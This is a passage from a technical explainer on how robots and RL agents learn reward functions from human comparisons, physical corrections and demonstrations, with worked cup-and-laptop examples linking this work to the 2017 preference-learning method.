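The optimiser adjusts the controls and calculates the resulting motion from the car's dynamics, so every question shows driving that the simulated car could do. This limits which pairs of trajectories the robot can show. It might learn most from two trajectories that differ only in speed, but a faster car also ends up at a different distance from the car ahead. However, the robot can set up situations that rarely occur on the road, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

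The robot picks each question for its immediate benefit, without planning later ones. Sadigh and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse this can be than the best possible strategy. If the best strategy removes a certain volume in k questions, their method removes at least 1 − ε of that volume in k × ln(1/ε) questions. For example, if the best strategy needs ten questions, theirs achieves at least 95% of the same reduction in about 30.

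The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question can't be expected to remove more volume if it is asked later. Each question therefore closes, on average, at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best strategy's total, and after l questions at most e^(−l/k) of the gap is left. The proof ignores sampling error and assumes the optimiser always finds the best question, which it may not. The bound is also relative to the best strategy, which will itself learn slowly if the car's dynamics allow no good questions.

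### Why identical trajectories get the top score

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a basic flaw in volume removal. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, every candidate reward function gives each answer a 50% chance. Each answer's average probability across candidates is then 0.5, the highest possible score. But either answer halves every candidate's probability, so the belief is unchanged after rescaling and the robot learns nothing.

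The flaw also undermines the bound on the number of questions. A robot that repeatedly compared a trajectory with itself would keep halving the volume and satisfy the bound. The proof of the flaw assumes that the probabilities of the possible answers add up to one, which is true of the Bradley–Terry model but not of the simpler function used to speed up sampling.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation problem. The optimiser tends to stop at a local optimum, which can be a more informative question than the one with the highest score.

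Even when the two trajectories differ, volume removal can favour questions that people can't answer. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 divides the range in half, but nobody could tell the two motions apart. Asking the user to choose between 2 and 8 would divide the range at the same point, and most people could answer.

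### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the question with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. They show that this equals a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's average uncertainty about the answer

The first term is high when the robot can't predict the user's answer. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the robot knew the user's weights, averaged over the candidate weights. It is high when the user would be close to guessing. The best question is therefore one that the user can answer confidently but the robot can't predict.

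We compare three questions in the cup example, under the original belief that both sets of weights are equally likely. Path D runs as low as possible, directly over the laptop (height 0, closeness 1). Path E runs as high as possible and well away from the laptop (height 1, closeness 0). All values except the volume score are in bits.

| Question | Volume removal score | Robot's uncertainty | User's average uncertainty | Information gain |
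|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| D or E | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Volume removal gives the useless first question the same score as the third, which is the most informative. Information gain ranks the questions correctly. All the gains are far below one bit because the rewards in this example are small, which makes mistakes common under the model.

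The new rule takes about as much computation as volume removal and has a similar guarantee about the information it gathers. If the questions come from a finite set, it gathers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information that the best sequence of questions would, using ln(1/ε) times as many questions. It can't meet this guarantee by asking about identical trajectories, because comparing them provides no information.

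Bıyık and colleagues add two further ways to spare the user effort. First, the user can answer "About Equal", which becomes more likely as the difference in reward shrinks. The robot learns from this answer too. In the cup example, with the setting the researchers used in simulation, it would lower the probability of (−1, −2) from 0.5 to 0.42, since a user who cares about the laptop is less likely to see A and B as equal. Second, the robot stops asking when no question is expected to provide enough information. The designer sets how many bits are enough for each question, for example based on how long it takes to answer. The researchers prove that, given these thresholds, this is the right time to stop.

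Information gain depends on an accurate model of how people choose. If a user finds some differences hard to see for reasons unrelated to reward, the robot will misjudge which questions are easy.

A different problem appears late in learning. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that information gain favours trajectories that score equally under the robot's current estimate of the reward. Once that estimate is nearly right, these trajectories earn almost no reward from the user, so someone who has taught the robot well may see it perform badly. The paper's method, CMA-ES-IG, combines information gain with an evolutionary search algorithm.

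Information gain also requires samples from the belief, so researchers long restricted it to rewards with few parameters. Zhou and Bıyık extend it to neural networks by keeping the belief over a few directions in which the network's parameters can change. They update this belief after each answer with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity.

### Asking several questions at once

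A robot that builds each question from scratch has to sample from its belief and solve an optimisation problem after every answer, while the user waits. Participants in the user study by Palan and colleagues complained about the speed. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) instead generate a batch of questions, ten in their experiments, and update the belief after the user has answered them all. The robot needs more questions in total, because the later ones in a batch can't build on the answers to the earlier ones, but it spends less time on each. Several people with similar preferences can also divide the questions among themselves.

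The robot can't just take the ten highest-scoring questions, since these tend to be near-copies of one another. Finding the best combination of ten from a shortlist of 200 is also impractical, because it would mean checking about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore try several shortcuts. One sorts the shortlist into clusters of similar questions and takes one from each. Another, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one until ten remain.

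Successive elimination provably removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best strategy would remove, using b × ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. With batches of ten, this bound allows ten times as many questions as the bound for asking one at a time. The bound is pessimistic because the proof counts only the best question in each batch and assumes the other nine remove nothing.

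Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, replace volume removal with information gain and choose batches with a determinantal point process, a mathematical tool for picking varied sets. In its simplest form, it scores a pair of questions like this:

score of a pair = (information in question 1 × information in question 2)² × (1 − similarity²)

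Similarity runs from near 0 for very different questions to 1 for identical ones, so a pair of identical questions scores zero. Suppose the robot has already chosen a question worth 0.16 bits. Adding a second question worth 0.16 bits with a similarity of 0.9 to the first would give the pair about half the score it would get from adding one worth 0.10 bits with a similarity of 0.1. For larger batches, the robot adds questions one at a time, always choosing the one that gives the highest score together with those already chosen.

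### Asking only about differences that change the path

Volume removal and information gain both aim to learn the weights. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, argue that this can waste questions, because different weights often lead to the same best path. If A and B are the only paths in the cup example and the height weight is −1, any laptop weight below about −0.14 makes B the better path, so it makes no difference for this task whether the laptop weight is −0.5 or −2.

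Wilde and colleagues instead measure how bad a mistake would be. They define regret as the cost (negative reward) of the path the robot takes divided by the cost of the best path, both computed with the user's weights. If the robot uses the weights (−1, 0) when the user's are (−1, −2), it takes path A at a cost of 1.8 when the best path has a cost of 0.5, so the ratio is 3.6. In the opposite case, it takes path B at a cost of 0.3 instead of 0.2, a ratio of 1.5. The robot adds the two ratios, which gives 5.1, and multiplies the sum by the probability of each set of weights. It scores every pair of sets in its sample this way and shows the user the best path for each set in the highest-scoring pair. For laptop weights of −0.5 and −2, both ratios are 1, the lowest possible value, so the robot has little reason to ask about them.

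This rule tends to produce easy questions, since the two paths differ considerably in cost under at least one plausible set of weights. But the ratio can be misleading when the best cost is close to zero, because even a trivial mistake then produces a very large ratio.

The rule also considers only the robot's current task so, as in coactive learning, it can leave weight errors that matter in other tasks. In the earlier example with the rearranged furniture, a laptop weight of −0.5 favours the low route and −2 favours the high one.

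One remedy is to ask about trajectories in other environments as well. Sadigh and colleagues already let their method choose where the cars start and what the other car does. *CRED* (2026) goes further by generating trajectories from different candidate weights in the belief while also adjusting the environment, searching for the combination with the highest information gain. In the cup example, it could move the laptop to where the candidates disagree most. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), found the correct reward within 15 rounds for simulated users.

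### Starting from a demonstration

Comparisons are slowest at the beginning, when almost any weights are possible. Palan and colleagues therefore have the user demonstrate the task first, even if clumsily, and use comparisons to refine the result. Their method, DemPref, gives each candidate a starting probability proportional to

e^(β × total reward of the demonstrations under those weights)

where β says how far to trust the demonstrations. The formula favours candidates that give the demonstrations a high reward, without checking whether other trajectories would have scored even higher. This makes it a rough guide, but it still directs the first questions to a more promising region than a belief in which everything is equally likely.

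DemPref can also keep the demonstration as an option in later questions. The user ranks it alongside two new trajectories, and the winner replaces it in the next question. Every question then includes at least one reasonable trajectory, which the optimiser alone can't guarantee. Ranking three trajectories also gives more information than choosing between two. Palan and colleagues compare this to the coactive method of Jain's group, although in DemPref the robot proposes the improvements.

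A demonstration can also mislead the robot. Someone carrying a cup may steer it carefully round the laptop but ignore its height. The robot could then start out confident about an unintended height preference and have to use its first questions to correct the error. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on earlier work that detects from the demonstrations which features a person attended to. The method keeps what the robot learned about those features and erases what it learned about relevant features that the person neglected. A language model estimates which features are irrelevant to the task, and the method sets their weights close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so information gain selects questions about them. In simulation, this improved on the standard starting belief by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask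 only a few questions.

Merker and colleagues have the robot tell the user which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. The robot then assumes that only those features affected the answer. This makes each answer easier to interpret if the user follows the instruction. But if the robot asks about height and the user rejects a path because it passes too close to a laptop, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about height.

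## Theory of physical corrections: what a push says about the reward

A robot that asks for comparisons chooses its questions and waits for the answers, but with physical corrections the person decides when to push. This usually happens midway through a task, and the robot has at most a second to respond.

### How a robot normally yields to a push

The most common response is impedance control, in which the arm behaves as if a spring and a shock absorber tied it to its planned path. Bajcsy and colleagues use a simple version:

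motor torque = stiffness × (planned position − actual position) + damping × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

If someone pushes the arm aside, it gives way, but it pulls back harder the further it moves from the planned path. Lower stiffness makes the arm easier to move. When the person lets go, the spring term returns the arm to the same path. Other controllers stop the arm after contact or make it feel weightless, but they don't change the plan either.

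In the cup example, the robot's weights are still (−1, 0) after the push, so the user has to hold the arm away from the laptop for the whole crossing.

Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that these weights are wrong, which assumes the push is intentional. The basic method would also learn from an accidental push, such as when someone bumps the arm while reaching for a pen.

### The problem the robot would ideally solve

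The researchers first define the best possible response, then simplify it until a robot can compute it in time. At each moment, the reward is

reward = (weights × features, added up) − λ × (size of the push)²

The positive number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the person's effort counts against pushing, so a push is worthwhile only if it improves the motion enough. The person knows the weights, but they are hidden from the robot. This makes the robot's problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which means choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Each push is an observation that carries information about the weights.

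To use that information, the robot needs to know how likely each push would be under each candidate set of weights. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the person as noisily rational:

chance of a push ∝ e^(total reward from then on, if the robot acts as well as possible after the push)

Better pushes are more likely, but any push is possible. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same assumption for a choice between two trajectories, whereas here the person chooses among all the forces they could apply. An ordinary controller in effect treats each push as equally likely under any reward weights, so the robot can learn nothing about the reward from being pushed.

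No known method solves this problem fast enough. A seven-joint arm has seven positions and seven velocities, each feature adds a hidden weight, and all of these numbers are continuous. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers couldn't solve even a toy problem exactly within a second, though it had only four dimensions of state and eight of observation. Calculating the probability of even one push under one set of weights requires working out the best behaviour for the rest of the task.

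### Five simplifications

The researchers first assume that the robot will learn the true weights at the next moment. The robot then has no reason to plan for future learning, and the problem splits into estimating the weights and acting on the estimate. The robot therefore never acts to find out what the person wants, unlike a robot that asks active queries.

They also replace the full belief over the weights with a single best estimate. This greatly reduces computation, but the robot no longer has a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Losey and O’Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, argue that a robot should "know what it does not know". Their method tracks the uncertainty with a Kalman filter, and the robot bases its plans on the features it is confident about.

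The third simplification is to plan a single trajectory, the best one under the robot's current weights, rather than compute a policy that covers every situation. The robot follows this trajectory with the impedance controller and, after each update, plans again from the original start to the goal. Planning from the arm's current position would be quicker, but then the arm would never resist the person's hand. Losey and colleagues want this resistance because it lets the person feel where the robot plans to go and whether it needs another correction.

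Next, the robot has to interpret the push itself. A push acts on one point of the path for an instant, but the robot computes features over the whole trajectory. It therefore bends its planned path to guess the one that the person had in mind:

intended path = planned path + μ × (smoothing matrix × push)

The number μ (mu) sets how far a given force bends the path. The smoothing matrix spreads the movement to the neighbouring points and keeps both ends fixed. Without it, only the pushed point would move, leaving a spike. Suppose the path has five points between its ends and a push moves the middle one by 3 cm. If the matrix penalises changes in velocity, as in the 2021 article, the points on either side move by 2 cm and the outermost two by 1 cm. The original 2017 method penalised changes in acceleration, which gives a smoother curve.

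The person may have intended a different shape, such as a detour only around the laptop. Bajcsy and colleagues add that preferences about timing would need another approach, since bending a path doesn't show that someone wanted the robot to slow down.

The robot can now compare two whole trajectories. It assumes that the person chose the intended path with a probability that rises with its reward and falls with its distance from the plan. Turning this into a proper probability means dividing by a total over every path the person might have intended. The last simplification, Laplace's method, estimates that total from the paths near the robot's plan:

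chance of the intended path ≈ e^(reward of intended path − reward of planned path − λ × squared distance between them)

Laplace's method works best around a function's maximum. The robot's plan maximizes the reward under its current weights, but people push when that plan is far from the best path under their own weights.

### The update

The robot starts from an initial guess at the weights and assumes that the true ones are probably nearby, following a bell curve whose variance is α. (This α is unrelated to the share of improvement in coactive learning.) Treating each push as a separate piece of evidence, it looks for the weights that maximise

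[sum over all pushes of (reward of intended path − reward of planned path)] − (squared distance from the initial weights) / 2α

The first part grows without limit as the weights get larger, and the second part holds them back. The λ term has gone because it doesn't depend on the weights. At the maximum, the slope is zero, which gives a simple rule for each push:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

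This has the same form as the coactive update, with α as the step size. The force of a push affects the weights only through how far it bends the path, so a hard push changes them more than a light one in the same direction.

In the cup example, path A has a height of 0.2 and a closeness to the laptop of 0.8. The user pushes the arm sideways, and the bent path has a height of 0.25 and a closeness of 0.5, like path C in the coactive example. The features change by (0.05, −0.3), so with a step size of 0.5, the weights move from (−1, 0) to (−0.975, −0.15).

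| Path | Starting weights (−1, 0) | After the push (−0.975, −0.15) | If only the laptop weight changes (−1, −0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, over the laptop | −0.200 | −0.315 | −0.320 |
| B, round the laptop | −0.300 | −0.308 | −0.315 |
| C, the bent path | −0.250 | −0.319 | −0.325 |

Path B now scores slightly better than A, so the robot goes round the laptop without further help. It doesn't follow the bent path, which has the lowest score of the three. On a real arm, a push lasts for many time steps and the robot updates and replans at each step, so the change is more gradual.

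Losey and colleagues tested how the later simplifications affect performance in a simulated task small enough for a robot to keep a full belief. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the robot with the full belief had a normalised regret of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the simplified method. This is a mild test, because the only unknown weight had two possible values in the full-belief version, and both robots assumed they would soon know its true value.

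Replanning takes up much of the available time. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, describe the method, which they had helped to develop, as practical only for simple tasks with a few features, because planners need more than a second for complex ones. Their alternative doesn't learn a reward function. It assumes that people push in proportion to the error in the robot's path, and it adjusts the path's parameters directly in under a millisecond. The designer has to choose those parameters, and when they were badly wrong, simpler methods that didn't learn eventually performed better.

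### Unintended learning

In the cup example, the weight on height also changed, from −1 to −0.975. The user only wanted the cup away from the laptop, but the arm happened to rise slightly as they pushed, so the robot's estimate of how much they mind height fell a little. This unintended learning introduces an error here, because the original height weight was correct.

Such side effects are hard to avoid with a seven-joint arm. Someone who presses the arm down towards the table can easily tilt the cup as well. If the accidental changes are random, they may cancel over many pushes, but people can also make the same error repeatedly. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. The robot learned a false preference about its distance from the person, who then had to make further corrections to undo it.

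*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018) introduced a remedy, which is to assume that each push is meant to change a single feature. Ideally, the robot would work out how its best path would change if it altered each weight in turn, then pick the weight whose effect most resembled the push. That calculation is too slow, so the paper assumes that changing a weight mainly affects the matching feature. The robot then only has to find the feature that changed most and update that feature's weight.

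For the cup, closeness changed by 0.3 and height by 0.05, so the robot updates only the laptop weight. The last column of the table shows that B still beats A, and the height weight stays at its correct value. The user can correct a different feature at the next moment, so the rule doesn't limit what they can teach over a whole task.

The rule depends on how the designer scales the features. If a tilt of a few degrees counted as much as moving the cup halfway across the table, the robot would often pick the wrong feature. The rule also discards part of any push meant to change two things. In the user study by Losey and colleagues, updating one feature at a time helped when two weights were wrong, but gave mixed results when only one was wrong.

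### Pushes that make sense only together

The update also treats every push as independent. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail when two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can move only one arm at a time, so pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone will infer that the person doesn't care about the bag.

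Learning from the final path after the person has finished avoids this mistake, but comes too late to help with the current task. The final path can also be a poor compromise, with the bag held properly in some parts and not in others.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence so far. After each push, they compute the reward of the resulting path under a candidate set of weights. They add these rewards, giving less weight to older ones, and subtract the person's total effort. They then compare this total with the best total that any sequence of the same number of pushes could have achieved under the same weights:

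chance of the sequence ≈ e^(total for the actual sequence − best possible total)

Comparing the total with the best possible one solves the problem with the bag. A person who cares about its shape gets a low total from the first push, but so would anyone who had to move the arms one at a time. The best possible total is therefore also low, and the push no longer counts as evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag.

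Finding the best total means choosing both when and how to push, which takes too long during the task. The researchers compute it beforehand for a set of candidate weights and store the results. In their experiment with two real arms and nine participants, the robot had to identify the correct reward from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time using sequences, 53% using only the final path, and 31% treating pushes as independent, which is no better than guessing. However, the researchers chose the task to make single pushes misleading, and a robot with many features would need to store many more candidates.

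### Pushes that no known feature explains

All these methods assume that the robot already has a feature for whatever the person cares about. If it doesn't, the update changes the weights on other features, as in coactive learning. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that keeping a full belief over the weights doesn't help, because the robot still only compares its hypotheses with each other and never checks whether any of them is correct.

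Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect such pushes by looking for wasted effort. The robot calculates how the push changed its known features, then finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount:

confidence = k / [2λ × (effort of actual push − effort of smallest equivalent push)]

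Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can apply force. Suppose height above the table is the only feature in the robot's reward model, and the user twists the arm to keep a mug upright, which also lowers the arm slightly. A light downward press would have lowered it just as much. Height therefore explains little of the user's effort, and the robot's confidence is low.

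To interpret these confidence values, the researchers collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. From these examples, the robot estimates the probability p that a new push is explicable, and scales its update roughly as follows:

new weights = old weights + step size × p × (difference in features)

If p were 0.1 in the cup example, the weights would move only to (−0.9975, −0.015) and the robot would stay on path A. The user would have to keep holding the arm away, as with an ordinary controller, but the robot wouldn't learn a false preference.

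The method can't detect a missing feature that varies with a known one. When 12 people demonstrated carrying a cup away from their bodies, some of their paths also avoided a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for people, so it inferred with high confidence that those paths were meant to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots get more features, because a larger set can explain almost any single push. It would take varied corrections to show that no single explanation fits them all.

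One way to get such variety is to let people move something other than the robot. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also lengthens the arm's path, changes its posture and moves it away from the table's edge. In their system, the robot's motion stays fixed while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must be the reason for the correction. In one test with a harmless cup beside the laptop, no model could identify from movements of the arm which object mattered, but one learned roughly the right preference once the laptop was moved separately. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves and have not yet studied how other people would use the system.

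### Learning without a list of features

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) removes the list altogether. Its reward model is a set of three neural networks that score the robot's state directly. The model learns from demonstrations, corrections, and preferences by turning each into comparisons.

For a demonstration, the program creates many slightly distorted copies and trains the networks to score the original above them. For a correction, it trains them to score the corrected stretch of the path above both the robot's original stretch and distorted copies of the correction. For rankings of complete trajectories, it uses only the rankings the person gave. In each case, a Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in scores into a probability, so the three kinds of feedback fit into one training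 objective. The robot can also ask the person to compare trajectories, choosing pairs that the three networks rank differently with high confidence.

Using the distorted copies requires a stronger assumption than the earlier methods make. It assumes that the correction is better than nearby paths as well as the robot's plan, which means that the person found the best path in the area. In the cup example, the user nudged the arm onto path C, which still crosses a corner of the laptop. Some distorted copies of C would pass further from the laptop, and the user would prefer them, but the training would teach the networks to score them lower than C.

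### Evidence about the reward or an example to copy

A robot can also simply imitate corrections, which is close to what Mehta and Losey tested in their second set of comparisons. In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a task, lets it try alone and takes over when it makes a mistake. The recording of the takeover joins the training data, and the robot's policy learns to reproduce the person's actions in similar situations. Mehta and Losey used a method of this type as one of their baselines.

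The two uses can lead to different behaviour after the same correction. If the robot imitates path C, it will carry the next cup over the corner of the laptop. If it treats C as evidence that the user dislikes closeness to the laptop, it will take path B. But imitation needs neither features nor a planner, so it suits large policies that turn camera images directly into movements. It works well if people take over skilfully, but it also copies their clumsy recoveries.

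Developers have the same choice with spoken corrections. If a user says "further from the laptop", a developer can pair the phrase with the movement that followed and train the policy to copy that movement. The robot can instead treat the phrase as a comparison, meaning that the user prefers a path further from the laptop to the current one.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) extends the evidence approach by also comparing moments in the robot's motion before the person intervened. The data are 876 corrections from 120 people. Like earlier work, the paper treats the corrected path as better than the rest of the robot's plan, but not necessarily the best possible. For the motion before the correction, one version of the method assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each earlier moment is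 ranked above each later one. Another assumes that the behaviour improved up to some point and then declined, and estimates where the peak was.

Because nobody can observe people's true preferences, Wang tested whether the learned values could identify a person's goal and predict when they would intervene. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for identifying goals, and those from before it were good for predicting interventions. Combining the two sets worked well for both tasks, including for people whose data the model had not seen. Timing is still indirect evidence, since a distracted person may step in late.

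A third approach uses corrections to limit what the robot practises. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), human corrections to an existing policy show which joints tend to move together and by how much. The robot then tries adjustments within those limits and keeps the ones that earn the most reward on the task. It isn't trained to copy the person's movements, so a clumsy correction can still point it towards the right kind of adjustment. But the reward comes from the task, not the person, so the robot gets better at a predefined job and can't learn that the user wants it done differently.

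## How the 2017 paper's method differs from the robotics methods

Most of the robotics methods need a designer to supply a list of features and a planner that can find a good path for any reward weights. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with neural networks and the planner with reinforcement learning, so that their method could handle tasks such as playing Atari games from the images on the screen.

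### Three processes at once

The method trains two kinds of network. The policy picks the actions. The reward model scores behaviour from the robot's observations and actions or, in the games, from the last four images. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. A program cuts clips from this behaviour and sends pairs of them to a person to compare.
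3. Another program trains the reward model to fit the person's answers so far.

The policy keeps training while the person looks at clips, and it switches to each new version of the reward model as soon as one is ready. Reinforcement learning with large networks can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anybody could score. Human feedback was practical here because people judged less than 1% of the experience and the reward model scored the rest.

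A drawback of the 2017 paper's method is that the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose algorithms that had worked with changing rewards before, advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the simulated robots. They also adjusted the TRPO setting that encourages varied actions, because a policy that stops exploring too early can't adapt when the reward model improves.

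In the robot tasks, a quarter of the questions show an untrained policy moving at random. After that, each time the policy's total practice time doubles, the person answers about half as many questions per hour of practice. The questions can't stop early because an improving policy reaches situations that nobody has judged yet.

### From an answer to a reward

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person picks the better of two clips, calls it a tie or says they can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs people couldn't judge. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers looked for the shortest length that avoided this.

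In the 2017 paper, the two clips being compared usually start from different situations. Wilson and colleagues and Sadigh and colleagues gave both trajectories the same start, which is only possible if the system can be reset at will. When the starts differ, a clip can look better just because the robot was already upright when it began. The 2017 researchers told the contractors who judged the games to consider only what happened in the clip, not how the player got into its situation.

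The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two totals. Training then reduces the loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log(predicted chance of the answer that the person gave)

An answer that the model gave a 90% chance adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it gave a 10% chance adds 2.3.

The Bradley–Terry model implies that people almost never choose the worse clip when the difference is large. In practice they sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is, so the method assumes that 10% of answers are random:

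predicted chance = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry chance) + 0.05

If the person picks a clip that the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 0.1% chance of being picked, the loss is 3.0 with this adjustment and 6.9 without it, so a single mistake has less effect.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. The researchers hold back about 37% of the data from each network to check that it isn't memorising answers. Because the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, the program rescales each network's output before averaging the three.

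The ensemble also selects the questions. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict the answer, and keeps the pairs for which the predictions vary most. If the three networks give the left clip chances of 10%, 50% and 90% in one pair, and all give it 50% in another, volume removal would give both pairs the same top score. The ensemble method favors the first pair, because the answer will show which of the networks is wrong. It gives a pair of identical clips a score of zero, so it avoids the flaw that Bıyık and colleagues later found in volume removal.

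Christiano and colleagues still call their rule a "crude approximation" and would have preferred to calculate the expected value of each answer. Three networks are a small sample of the reward functions that could fit the data. The clips also come only from the policy's own behavior, whereas Sadigh and colleagues' method can construct an informative situation.

### The update that the methods share

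Although the method looks very different, it learns from an answer in nearly the same way as the robotics methods. This is easiest to see if a linear reward takes the place of the networks. Let P be the predicted chance of the user's choice, leaving aside the 10% of random answers. The loss is −log P, and P depends on the weights only through the difference in reward between the two options. A step of gradient descent then gives

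new weights = old weights + step size × (1 − P) × (features of the chosen option − features of the other)

Coactive learning and physical corrections use the same difference in features but leave out the factor (1 − P). In the cup example, the robot starts with weights of (−1, 0), and P is about 0.475 for a user who prefers path B to path A. The table shows the weights after this one piece of feedback, assuming for the physical correction that the user's push bends path A into path B.

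| Method | Multiple of the feature difference (0.1, −0.7) | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning | 1 | (−0.90, −0.70) |
| Physical correction, step size 0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.95, −0.35) |
| Bradley–Terry loss, step size 1 | 0.525 | (−0.95, −0.37) |

All three robots now prefer path B. In coactive learning, the factor (1 − P) would make little difference because it lies between 0.5 and 1. The user's pick from the ranked list can't score above the robot's proposal, so P is at most 0.5.

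An answer that the model predicted with 99% confidence moves the weights by only a hundredth of the feature difference, so training concentrates on surprising answers. This effect matters more when the method doesn't choose the questions itself. Assuming that some answers are random limits the effect. If the Bradley–Terry chance of an answer was 0.1%, the multiple of the feature difference falls from almost 1 to about 0.02, because under that assumption the answer is probably a mistake.

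For a neural network, the formula is the same except that each feature is replaced by the effect of one network parameter on the clip's total reward. These effects change as the network learns, so the program goes over the same comparisons many times, while a coactive learner uses each correction once. Sadigh and colleagues' robot uses P to update a probability distribution over possible weights instead of adjusting a single set.

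### One formula for all kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain why the methods are so similar. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person is more likely to pick options with a higher reward:

chance of a choice = e^(β × reward of the chosen option) / (the same expression added up over all the options)

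The number β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks good options. When β is 0, they choose at random. With two options and a β of 1, the choice model is the Bradley–Terry formula.

To use the formula, a designer has to decide what the options were and which trajectory each of them stands for.

| Feedback | Options | Trajectory that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
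| Improvement, as in coactive learning | The robot's trajectory and the user's | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every displacement the person could have given the arm | The planned path, bent by that displacement |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the path as planned |

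The person can see the options in a comparison, but in the other cases the designer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead the robot to a worse reward. In the cup example, suppose the weights (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) are equally likely, β is 1, and the user returns path C, which crosses a corner of the laptop. If the designer treats C as an improvement, with A and C as the options, the probability of the true weights (−1, −2) rises from 0.5 to 0.57. If the designer treats C as a demonstration, with A, B and C as the options, it falls to 0.45, because a user who minded the laptop would more likely have picked B.

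A robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative at first and comparisons later, which supports the order Palan and colleagues chose by hand. The person's choice of feedback can also be informative. For example, someone who switches the robot off when they could have nudged it probably thinks the path was very bad.

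Calculating with the formula exactly is usually too slow, so each group approximated it in its own way. The other differences are practical.

| | Coactive learning (Jain and colleagues) | Active queries (Sadigh and colleagues) | Physical corrections (Bajcsy and colleagues) | The 2017 paper (Christiano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Improves a proposed trajectory | Picks the better of two trajectories | Pushes the arm during the task | Picks the better of two clips |
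| Behaviour judged | A whole trajectory | A whole, short trajectory | A moment, which the robot extends to the whole path | One to two seconds |
| Form of reward | Weighted sum of given features | Weighted sum of given features | Weighted sum of given features | Neural networks without given features |
| Uncertainty | Not tracked | Belief over all possible weights | Not tracked; one best estimate | Disagreement among three networks |
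| Choice of query | The robot shows its current best trajectory | An optimiser builds the pair | The person decides when to push | The program picks clips on which the networks disagree |
| Amount of feedback | About five corrections per task | Tens of comparisons in later studies with people | A few pushes | 700 comparisons for a simulated robot, 5,500 for a game |
| Source of behaviour | Planner | Trajectory optimiser | Planner, run again after each push | Reinforcement learning |

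### Given features or learned networks

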